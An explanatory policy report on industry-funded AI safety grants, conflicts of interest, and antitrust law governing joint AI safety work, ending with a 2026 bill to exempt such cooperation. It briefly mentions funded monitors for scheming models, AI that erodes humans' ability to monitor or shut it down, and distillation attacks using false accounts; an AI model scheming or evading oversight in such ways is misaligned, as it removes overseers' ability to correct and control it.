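Most of the grants fund work the donors need. Frontier developers have published policies that tie safeguards to their models' capabilities relating to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so they have to test for those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum has its own programmes on AI and biology and on AI and cybersecurity.

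But research that is useful to the donors can also be scarce. Silva found only 12 conference papers in six years on dangerous abilities and biological risk, fewer than on alignment theory. The fund's seven grants could add a good deal to that. The count overstates the shortage, because companies and nonprofits publish many such tests outside conferences, and because Silva's method gave each paper a single topic, so some cybersecurity tests were probably classified as attacks on models. Still, the fund did not simply pay for what academics were already doing. It gave nothing to interpretability or alignment training, the two crowded fields that companies also favour. Its two grants on interacting agents funded a subject on which three of its four company donors had published nothing by mid-2024.

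The fund did not support any alignment theory, the general study of what would make a very capable system safe. It also did not support any studies of the donors' own conduct, such as whether developers follow their published safety policies or report incidents fully. Auditing is the closest of Silva's categories to such studies, and it is nearly as rare as biological testing.

Eleven grants with no comparison group are very weak evidence. If a tenth of the worthwhile proposals had been about the donors' conduct and the fund had chosen without regard to topic, it would have funded none of them 31% of the time. If the true share were a quarter, that would happen only 4% of the time. Nobody outside the fund knows how many such proposals there were, and there may have been none, because none of the three calls asked for them. The fund's assurance that criticism of donors would not rule out an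 award could protect a critical applicant from biased reviewers, but a study of corporate conduct would still be outside the scope of a call about viruses.

### What the companies know

Companies know about unreleased models and see how people try to misuse current ones, which is a good reason to let them help set the agenda. A committee of outsiders could easily spend $500,000 on a test that next month's models will all pass. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of interviews with experts, reports that several participants worried about commercial influence and the neutrality of company research, but it also stresses the value of companies' research staff and data from real use.

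The fund's emphasis on measurement also appears outside industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts risk assessment first among its areas of research, with separate sections on evaluating systems and on the risk of losing control of them. Outside experts can also have commercial interests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with co-authors from the security company Irregular, discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services.

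A company can steer money towards a problem because it is urgent, or away from another because it is embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which happened from the list of grants. A fund can get most of the benefit of the companies' knowledge by letting them propose topics and explain their reasons publicly, without letting them veto topics that others propose.

### Matching safeguards to the five influences

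| Influence | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the call | People without company ties write part of it, and some of the money is open to any safety topic | Researchers may still guess what the donors want |
| Choice of grantees | Independent reviewers, and a published count of rejected proposals by topic | Few experts have no ties to the companies |
| Access to models and data | A written guarantee for a fixed period, with the same terms for critics | The company decides what data it keeps |
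| Review before publication | A contract that limits review to privacy and dangerous details, with a deadline | Someone must judge what is dangerous |
| Hope of renewal | Longer grants, and a separate body that decides on renewal | The field has few other large funders |

The table omits disclosure, the most common safeguard, because it does not block any of the five. When authors do disclose their ties, readers can better decide how far to trust a paper. In the study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent company ties in 42% of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests. The true figure was probably higher, because when they checked editors' CVs, they could trace only 14% of the years of company funding in public records.

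Better disclosure forms would help with part of this. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist that tells authors to report free computing and model access as well as money, whether or not they think the support affected the research. This is a sensible standard now that companies give so much in kind. The paper itself reports no company support and roughly $70 of model access, covered by a public grant. But even perfect disclosure covers only studies that were carried out.

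Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, makes it harder to change the analysis to suit a sponsor, but it does not ensure that the plan is fair. In the 2020 election study, people who left Facebook cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The chance of seeing such a result if leaving had no effect was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the researchers did not treat the result as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had used a looser threshold of 10% in research on the benefits of its platform. Each choice is defensible, but together they make benefits easier to find than harms. Outside reviewers, like those on the Health Effects Institute's separate review committee, are more likely to notice this imbalance if they see the plan as well as the finished paper.

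Abdalla and Abdalla prefer a stronger remedy, sequestration, which means ending or sharply limiting financial ties between companies and researchers. This would remove nearly all the influence that comes through grants, but researchers would lose the grants. It would not address the problem of access, which independent researchers might find harder to get.

Strauss and colleagues propose separating access to company data from funding. Verified academics would receive limited samples of data from deployed systems, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would get some legal protection, since the records might otherwise be used against them in court. The chatbot team could then get its data without relying on the developer's goodwill, but it would still need funding for the study.

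The AI Safety Fund could fairly cheaply set aside money for grants on any safety question, including questions about its donors. A fifth of the $5 million in its second round would have covered two such grants of average size. If no good proposals had come in, the fund could have spent the money on its usual subjects.

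## Antitrust law on joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the US Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. The legal risk to members of a joint safety project depends largely on which of two tests a court would apply.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

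Under *per se illegality*, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without asking what effect it had. This rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Showing that a fixed price was fair is no defence. The Justice Department can prosecute these agreements as crimes, and the people responsible face up to ten years in prison.

The *rule of reason* applies to most other agreements and usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. Most lawsuits fail at the first step, but defending against one is slow and expensive.

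Joint projects often come with side agreements, which need their own justification. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a side agreement can be lawful if it is subordinate to a legitimate project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose six AI developers build a test for dangerous biological knowledge together. They could agree to keep the questions secret, because a leak would ruin the test. A promise not to build their own tests would be much harder to justify.

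Customers and rivals can sue too, and they can normally recover three times what they lost. A company fairly sure it would win might still avoid a joint project because of the small chance of having to pay very large damages.

### The research statutes of 1984 and 1993

Congress passed a law in 1984 that reduced that risk for joint research, and extended the law to joint production in 1993. The current version, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, includes changes made in 2004. It does two things, only one of which requires paperwork.

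First, the statute guarantees the rule of reason. Courts may not treat a joint venture that fits the statute's definition as illegal per se under federal law or similar state laws. They must consider all the relevant effects on competition, including competition in research itself. Effects on research competition matter for safety work because the economic model of joint research predicts that rivals who set their research budgets together will sometimes do less research.

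The definition covers two or more parties that work together on theoretical analysis, experiments, basic engineering techniques, prototypes, or the collection and exchange of research information. They can do the work in a shared laboratory or by contract, and they can keep the results to themselves. Building a biological test together would almost certainly qualify. A fund that pays universities to build one probably would too, since the companies would be contracting for systematic study.

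The exclusions are more revealing. The statute doesn't protect:

- exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the project doesn't reasonably need
- agreements that divide up a market
- agreements that restrict what members produce or provide to customers outside the venture
- agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the venture reasonably needs the restriction to protect confidential information or its own results

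An agreement to hold back new models would fall under the third exclusion. A promise to leave research on a subject to the joint programme would fall under the fourth. Judge Kessler considered a similar understanding about biological research in the tobacco case.

The second protection limits damages, but only for ventures that notify the government. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a member may send the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the names of the parties and a description of the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, normally within 30 days. The rest of the filing stays confidential. To keep its protection, the venture must also report changes in membership within 90 days.

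After that, anyone who successfully sues over conduct that the notice covers can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. If a small developer proved that a venture had illegally cost it $20 million, the members would owe about $20 million instead of $60 million. Members can also recover their own legal costs if a claim against them is frivolous.

The agencies can still investigate a venture and sue to stop it after being notified, because notification does not amount to approval. A plaintiff can also still win a case against the venture. For joint production, but not for research alone, the damages limit also depends on where the venture has its main facilities and who controls its members.

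The 2004 changes gave similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of those involved, follow due process, allow appeals and work by consensus. A standards body controlled by three AI companies would struggle to meet these requirements. Even if it qualified, the protection would cover the organisation and not the companies taking part, which could still owe triple damages.

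### Who has filed

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the AI Safety Fund appears to have notified the government under the statute. The Forum may have decided that the risk of a lawsuit was too small to justify filing. The 90-day period for notifying the government of its 2023 arrangements has passed, but a new written agreement for a new venture would start a new period. Filing would reveal little new, because the Forum already publishes its members and aims.

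MLCommons, an industry and academic group that measures the performance of AI systems, has filed for antitrust protection. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists more than 40 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia, Alibaba and Baidu. It says they plan to do joint research on measuring and validating machine learning and to publish the results. MLCommons started with tests of speed but has since released a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, which makes it the closest thing to an AI safety venture with this protection.

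MLCommons has kept its protection up to date by reporting changes in its membership. It did so in February 2025, according to a later Department of Justice notice, and again in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *MLCommons Adds Worldwide Tech Pals, Bids Some Farewell* (2026). Direct rivals, some of them Chinese, can evidently use the statute for joint AI testing without much difficulty.

### The guidelines that disappeared

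For 24 years companies also had official guidelines on how the agencies weighed the benefits and harms of cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued them in April 2000, and included "safety zones" in which they would not normally challenge a project. The general zone covered projects whose participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market (Steptoe, *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum's members almost certainly have far more than 20% of any market for frontier models.

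A separate safety zone for research would have been more useful to them. It applied if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with the joint one. SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers could plausibly have counted toward the three, though each would have needed the means and the incentive to do closely similar research. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

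The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges Updating the Collaboration Guidelines* quotes their complaint that the document relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI. The agencies offered no replacement and told companies to rely on the statutes and court decisions, according to Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches*. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that they had already withdrawn older health-care policy statements that included safety zones for some information exchanges.

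The withdrawal took away a fairly easy way for companies to predict whether the government would object to a joint project, but it did not make any such project illegal. The guidelines had only described how two agencies intended to use their discretion, and they did not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The research statutes stayed in force.

On 23 February 2026 the agencies, under new leadership, opened a public inquiry into what new guidance should cover. In the Federal Trade Commission's announcement, chairman Andrew Ferguson blamed his predecessors for leaving "millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

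The DOJ and FTC received conflicting comments. In *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics asks them to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% zone for research, arguing that research deserves the higher limit because so much of its benefit goes to others. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose special treatment for particular industries and want information sharing assessed case by case. They can bring antitrust cases themselves, so companies could not rely completely on lenient federal guidance.

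#### Business review letters

Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The Department responds with a *business review letter*, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A business review letter covers only the plan described and does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and the Department can later change its position. Still, a company that has disclosed its plan and received a favourable answer is in a much better position than one that proceeds without asking.

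A close precedent comes from the electricity industry. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, asked the Justice Department whether its members could share information about cybersecurity threats. The Department said it had no intention of challenging the plan, under which members would not share price information. In 2020 the Department reviewed Avanci's plan to license many companies' 5G patents together. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the Department found the plan unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license separately.

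A similar letter could suit AI safety projects. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several antitrust experts preferred such letters to a new law, although one stressed that agencies would have to answer promptly and another doubted that today's agencies would handle them well. A senior US official said the agencies need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether any are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

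### Two agreements that held back cleaner cars

Joint technical work can reduce safety as well as improve it. Antitrust authorities have twice acted against carmakers for cooperating on pollution controls, objecting both times that none of the companies had tried to do better than the others.

#### The American smog case

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The companies had been working together on vehicle pollution since 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free.

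The agreement would have required a company with a good device to let everyone use it. But the government alleged that the carmakers had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date and not to advertise a lead over one another. Under those terms, a carmaker would gain nothing by inventing a better device. The economic theory of joint research predicts this result when companies share all their findings but pay for their research separately.

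The carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which would have made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 cars. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own controls to their 1966 models.

The companies settled within the year without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them. It also required them to license existing patents to anyone, free of charge.

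#### The European diesel case

In the second case, the European Commission decided in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally restricted competition between 2009 and 2014. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement.

Engineers from the companies had met regularly to discuss a system that injects a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. According to the Commission, they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and each could be sure from their contacts that the others would not compete by doing so.

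This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, so it reduced the fines slightly. The three companies had not fixed prices, and the Commission did not find that they had coordinated on cheating. The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

The Commission also told the companies that they could standardise the filler opening for AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. This cooperation helped the system work, while the agreement on tanks limited how well each car would perform. AI developers could make a similar distinction by agreeing on a common format for a biological test, but not on how strong their safeguards will be.

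### Why safety is a weak defence

AI companies might reply that their agreement would make them more careful, whereas the carmakers agreed to do less. The main obstacle to that defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public. The argument was plausible, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether it was true. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and would have to make that argument to Congress instead.

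The Court repeated the point in 2021 in *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about the college sports association's limits on benefits for athletes. It ruled that the association's social or educational purpose did not entitle it to special treatment.

Safety can still count under the rule of reason if it takes the form of better products or better-informed customers. A joint test that lets hospitals compare how often different models give dangerous advice would help developers compete on safety. But if developers agreed to postpone their next models because racing one another had made them careless, the benefit would come from competing less, which is the same argument the engineers made.

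Not everyone reads the case so strictly. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's discussion opposed an exemption, and several thought existing law could distinguish real safety cooperation from a disguised cartel. One expert, citing the engineers' case, objected that courts cannot properly weigh harm to competition against unrelated benefits. Another said industries have long used safety to justify standards that hurt competition.

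In one well-known example, which reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep a plastic alternative out of an influential building code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The steel makers had cited fire safety, but the Court refused to give them antitrust immunity for packing the meeting.

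No court has yet accepted danger to the public as a reason for rival AI developers to slow down together. A judge might be more sympathetic to a claim about catastrophic risk than to one about engineering fees, but a lawyer could not responsibly promise that a court will accept it.

### The European exemption for research agreements

EU law has a similar general ban on agreements that restrict competition, but it expressly allows those whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share. A *block exemption* spares companies from proving this for each agreement of a certain type. The current exemption for research took effect on 1 July 2023 and runs until mid-2035.

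The European exemption applies to joint research and to research that one party pays another to do. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they make the agreement. If the project succeeds and their share grows past the limit, they keep the exemption for two more years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the European reasoning that such cooperation works best when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets.

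The exemption normally applies only if all the parties have full access to the final results. They lose it if they fix prices, restrict output, or stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project ends.

The largest AI developers would often exceed the 25% market share limit, depending on how the Commission defined the market. Exceeding it would not by itself make their agreement illegal, but they would have to assess the agreement themselves under the general rules and risk being wrong. The exemption therefore gives the most certainty to smaller developers, whose cooperation was already less likely to harm competition.

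### Five kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

Felstead's list of useful cooperation between AI companies includes joint testing, sharing incident reports, common standards and a pause in development if models cross a safety threshold. The law treats these very differently. The order of the five below is a judgement based on the statutes and cases, since no court has ruled on any of them for frontier AI.

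| Cooperation | Likely test in the US | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside researchers | Rule of reason | A side agreement to stay out of the fund's subjects |
| Joint research | Rule of reason, which the 1984 statute guarantees | Members learn one another's product plans, or do less research of their own |
| Sharing threat data | Rule of reason | The exchange spreads to commercial plans, or members jointly cut off a customer |
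| Common release standards | Usually the rule of reason | The standard shuts out rivals or becomes a ceiling on safety |
| Agreed delay | Possibly per se illegality | The agreement itself restricts what customers can buy |

**Agreed delay** carries the most antitrust risk because the agreement covers the companies' own products. Customers would have to wait for better models, and no company could win business by releasing one early. The research statute would not protect the agreement, and the engineers' case undermines its best defence. Even if a court used the rule of reason, the companies would have to show that the delay helped competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have sought an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A company that decides independently to delay its own model needs no exemption, since section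 1 applies only to agreements.

The antitrust risk of **common release standards** varies more. It is fairly low for a published test that any developer can choose to run. It rises if the companies promise one another not to release a model that fails, and again if passing requires a laboratory or staff that only large companies can afford. A standard can also reduce safety if the companies treat the minimum as all they will do, as happened with the AdBlue agreement.

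**Sharing threat data** is much easier to defend, because a rival learns almost nothing about prices or future products from a warning about a new jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define what members could share. Some threats are also commercial, however. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. The risk would be modest if each used the warnings to protect its own service, but if they agreed to refuse service to a particular rival, that company could sue them for a boycott.

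Sending the information through the Forum would not remove the antitrust problem. The state attorneys general oppose automatic protection for exchanges that use an intermediary or contain only old or aggregated data.

Joint research ranks slightly lower in antitrust risk because it has statutory protection, but the order could reverse in a particular case. A narrow exchange of jailbreaks is probably safer than a project in which rivals test one another's unreleased models, since testers would learn what their rivals planned to release and roughly when. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only public ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites that limit as a possible effect of antitrust uncertainty, though the companies also had a commercial reason to keep their unreleased models from each other.

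### Why a grant fund carries the least risk

A pooled grant fund can support research without affecting what the companies sell. Each developer pays in, and a university uses the money to study how to detect a dangerous ability. The developers still set their own prices and release dates, and they can do their own research on the same subject. If the university publishes its results, rivals outside the fund can use them too, so those rivals would have trouble showing that the fund had shut them out.

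The companies also have little need to talk to one another, because they can send money to an administrator, suggest topics in writing and wait for the results. This gives them fewer chances for the collusion that researchers have looked for in joint ventures.

A pool of about $10 million is also far too small to replace the companies' own research, so a plaintiff would find it very hard to show that it had reduced competition in research. Companies in a fund buy research jointly, and buyers can break the law by agreeing to hold down what they pay. But academics have many other sources of money, and the AI Safety Fund's grant caps of $600,000 or less could not plausibly lower the price of university research in general.

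The remaining risk comes mostly from what companies agree to or discuss in connection with the fund. If donors agreed that paying into it excused them from studying a subject themselves, the agreement would resemble the one in the American smog case. Employees of rival companies on an advisory committee could also discuss unreleased models while deciding what to fund. That risk probably rose a little when the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies oversee, took over the AI Safety Fund. Independent reviewers, written agendas and a lawyer at the meetings would remove most of that risk.

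A clearly lawful fund can also support some of the work that would be riskier for the companies to do together. Instead of testing one another's unreleased models, developers could each give an outside team access under a separate confidentiality agreement, and the fund could pay for the team's time. The team would publish what it learned about the tests without passing one company's plans to another. Miller argues more generally in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

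## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation

Antitrust law poses little risk to a grant fund, but in 2026 AI companies and their allies told Congress that it was hindering other kinds of safety cooperation. In July, two senators introduced a bill to exempt some of that cooperation, mainly to stop foreign developers from copying American models. By September, the debate had shifted to whether the law should let rivals slow AI development together, and a group of subscribers had sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to do so.

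### What Meserole told Congress

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee in June about distillation, in which a foreign lab opens accounts with an American company, often under false names, asks the company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Just Security, Meserole said American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months.

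Each company sees only the accounts on its own service. If a lab spreads its prompts over three companies, each may see too little to recognise the pattern. The companies could find it more easily by comparing network addresses, account behaviour and hashed prompts. (Hashing turns a text into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.) Yet Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

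Meserole was in a good position to know whether that discussion had taken place. His admission is also more believable because it is slightly embarrassing for a safety forum that its members have not discussed how to respond to a threat they call serious. His explanation for the silence is weaker evidence, because the companies that fund the Forum would benefit from an exemption and have other reasons to keep quiet. For instance, a company might not want its rivals to know how many false accounts it had missed, and might be more comfortable citing legal caution.

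Distillation is also a commercial problem, because a cheap copy takes customers from the original. The safety argument is that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. If the foreign lab then releases the copy's weights publicly, nobody can monitor how people use it. That danger is real, but the testimony is mainly about protecting models from theft and barely addresses whether antitrust law holds back safety research.

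### Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

The Law Reform Institute, which drafted its own proposal for an exemption in 2025, has made the fullest case that antitrust law deters cooperation. In Just Security, it gives the example of a researcher who finds a weakness that probably affects a rival company's model too and wants to call a colleague there. Lawyers at the researcher's company can't approve the call quickly, because whether it is legal depends heavily on the facts, and a busy researcher may give up. A startup with no antitrust lawyer is even less likely to make the call.

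The existing ways to reduce antitrust risk don't suit an informal warning. The research statutes protect ventures with written agreements, which such a warning lacks. The Justice Department can take months to review a plan. The guidelines that might have reassured a company lawyer were withdrawn in 2024.

The evidence that this happens often is mostly second-hand. The institute's authors report that in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers frequently blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for limiting cooperation. They also quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams would block significant cooperation between ordinary employees. The authors concede that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. They disclose that they advised the bill's sponsors on it, so they are also interested parties.

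Some cooperation has gone ahead without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement the same year. Lawyers and experts spent about a year working out what that agreement could cover, so the law may have delayed it. An article in Lawfare argues that companies may avoid lawful cooperation merely because they think an enforcer might object. If so, showing that a project is legal doesn't rule out that fear of the law affected it.

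Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that some companies hesitated to share warnings about cyberattacks because their lawyers had advised them of antitrust risks. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not stand in the way, and in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which includes an antitrust exemption. The sponsors of the AI bill say that the 2015 law has enabled sharing for a decade. But they cite no figures, and sharing would probably have grown anyway as attacks became more common. A count of warnings exchanged before and after the law, in industries with different levels of antitrust risk, would be much better evidence.

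Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the AI bill partly because it would take away the companies' "excuse for staying silent". That argument works even if the companies exaggerate their fears. If an exemption passed and they still shared little, outsiders would know that antitrust law had not been the main obstacle. A favourable letter from the Justice Department about one exchange could provide a similar test without a new law.

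### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation, weaponisation or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens US national security
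- substantial help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, restrict it or shut it down
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
- weak security that creates such a risk, or that lets one of the four countries gain unauthorised access

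The bill has two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or "assistance" about these risks in good faith. It doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

The bill's ban on boycotts could interfere with its best-known purpose. Companies could warn one another about a suspicious account, but agreeing to block it might count as a boycott.

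The second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. Suppose four developers find that their next models could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and agree to hold them back for three months while they build safeguards. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the delay, but could then proceed without approval or a reply. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why the new models were late.

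If a customer sued, the developers would have to prove it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action could have another purpose. That could be hard to prove, because a delay also cuts spending and gives each company longer to sell its current model. The exemption is a defence and would not stop anyone from suing, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise against the agreement.

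The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement, however well meant, would probably increase the covered risks overall. But the bill does not require an agreement's benefits to be proportionate to its harms. If the four developers sincerely held back their models for two years to reduce risk by a tiny amount, the bill would not let a court stop them because of the harm to customers.

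An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, was stricter on this point. It would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Either could have removed the exemption by determining that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", whatever their motives. The July bill drops that test and the FTC's role. This gives companies more certainty but leaves the government with less power over an agreement that is sincere yet goes too far.

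The sponsors' press releases present the bill quite differently. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) is about Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delayed releases. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) also emphasises foreign theft, but it describes the exemption for delays and names the Frontier Model Forum as one body through which companies could cooperate.

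Google is the only frontier developer on Schiff's list of endorsers. The others include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign on AI risk, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration. Banks also quotes Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division until early 2026. She acknowledges that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but considers the exemption well designed to limit that harm. Her support carries some weight because her job was to bring the cases the bill would restrict.

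### Whether the bill would cover research money

The bill defines "assistance" as including "software, hardware, data, personnel, and other resources". Money is a resource in ordinary English, and "including" means the list isn't complete. The bill also protects work to identify, evaluate, test and analyse the covered risks, which covers a good deal of research. So a court would probably accept that companies paying into a fund for biological tests were providing assistance.

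There is a reasonable argument against this reading. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. A company can lend software, hardware, data and staff directly to a security project, whereas money must first be spent on something. Computing credits and model access would fit the list better than cash. If Congress wants to cover grants, it could remove the doubt by adding the word "funding".

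Even if the exemption covers funding, it would not apply to every safety grant. It would cover most of the AI Safety Fund's second-round projects, because they deal with biological or cyber misuse, and it would also cover the monitors for scheming. It would not cover a study of whether chatbots make people dependent on them. The new training method for honesty is a harder case, because it might help people oversee AI but would also make a better product. Donors would have to show that improving the product was no more than an insubstantial part of their purpose.

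Donors might not want to rely on the exemption. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first prove harm to competition, whereas under the bill, the companies would have to prove their purpose. They could use both defences, but the existing one is easier.

The second exemption creates a different problem for research because it covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation". Donors could agree, for example, to leave all tests of a certain dangerous ability to their pooled fund, arguing that separate tests would increase the chance of a leak. This could be sensible, but it could also keep several companies from discovering awkward facts, as the understanding among tobacco companies allegedly did. The Justice Department could challenge the agreement by showing that it would increase risk, but independent researchers would be unlikely to know the agreement existed, since the notice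 would be secret.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill nearly every year, so legislators often try to attach measures that might not pass on their own. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the defence bill earlier that year. A provision in a draft bill can become law only if the House and Senate agree on a single text. There is no sign that Congress had enacted an exemption by early December, in the defence bill or separately.

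The exemption's chances probably depend on which half of the proposal legislators consider. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but in the autumn it objected to an exemption that would let them slow down together. A bill limited to sharing information might therefore face less opposition, but it would leave out permission for a joint slowdown, which some of the companies now want most.

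### From sharing warnings to slowing down

The Law Reform Institute makes a serious argument for letting companies agree on delays, and the argument doesn't depend on stopping AI development. One proposal is to give only trusted partners access to a powerful new model at first, so that foreign labs have less chance to copy it. This won't work if a rival puts a comparable model on general sale the same week. Several companies might also want to give the government more than the 30 days that a recent executive order suggests for voluntary testing before release, but each would hesitate to do so alone for fear of losing customers to a company that gave only 30.

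These agreements would restrict what customers could buy, so a court might find them illegal per se. Anthropic had suggested a larger step, a coordinated and verified pause, because it was worried about AI systems that could design their own successors. In June, Felstead (2026) raised the same legal problem with that idea in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

The dispute became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Amodei wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' talks but should at least issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably that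 day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Altman's remark counts against the claim that antitrust law makes safety cooperation impossible. But he may have had safety standards in mind, which are easier to defend than an agreed slowdown. A waiver from the administration would protect companies less than Amodei's wording suggests. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but customers and states could still sue unless Congress changed the law.

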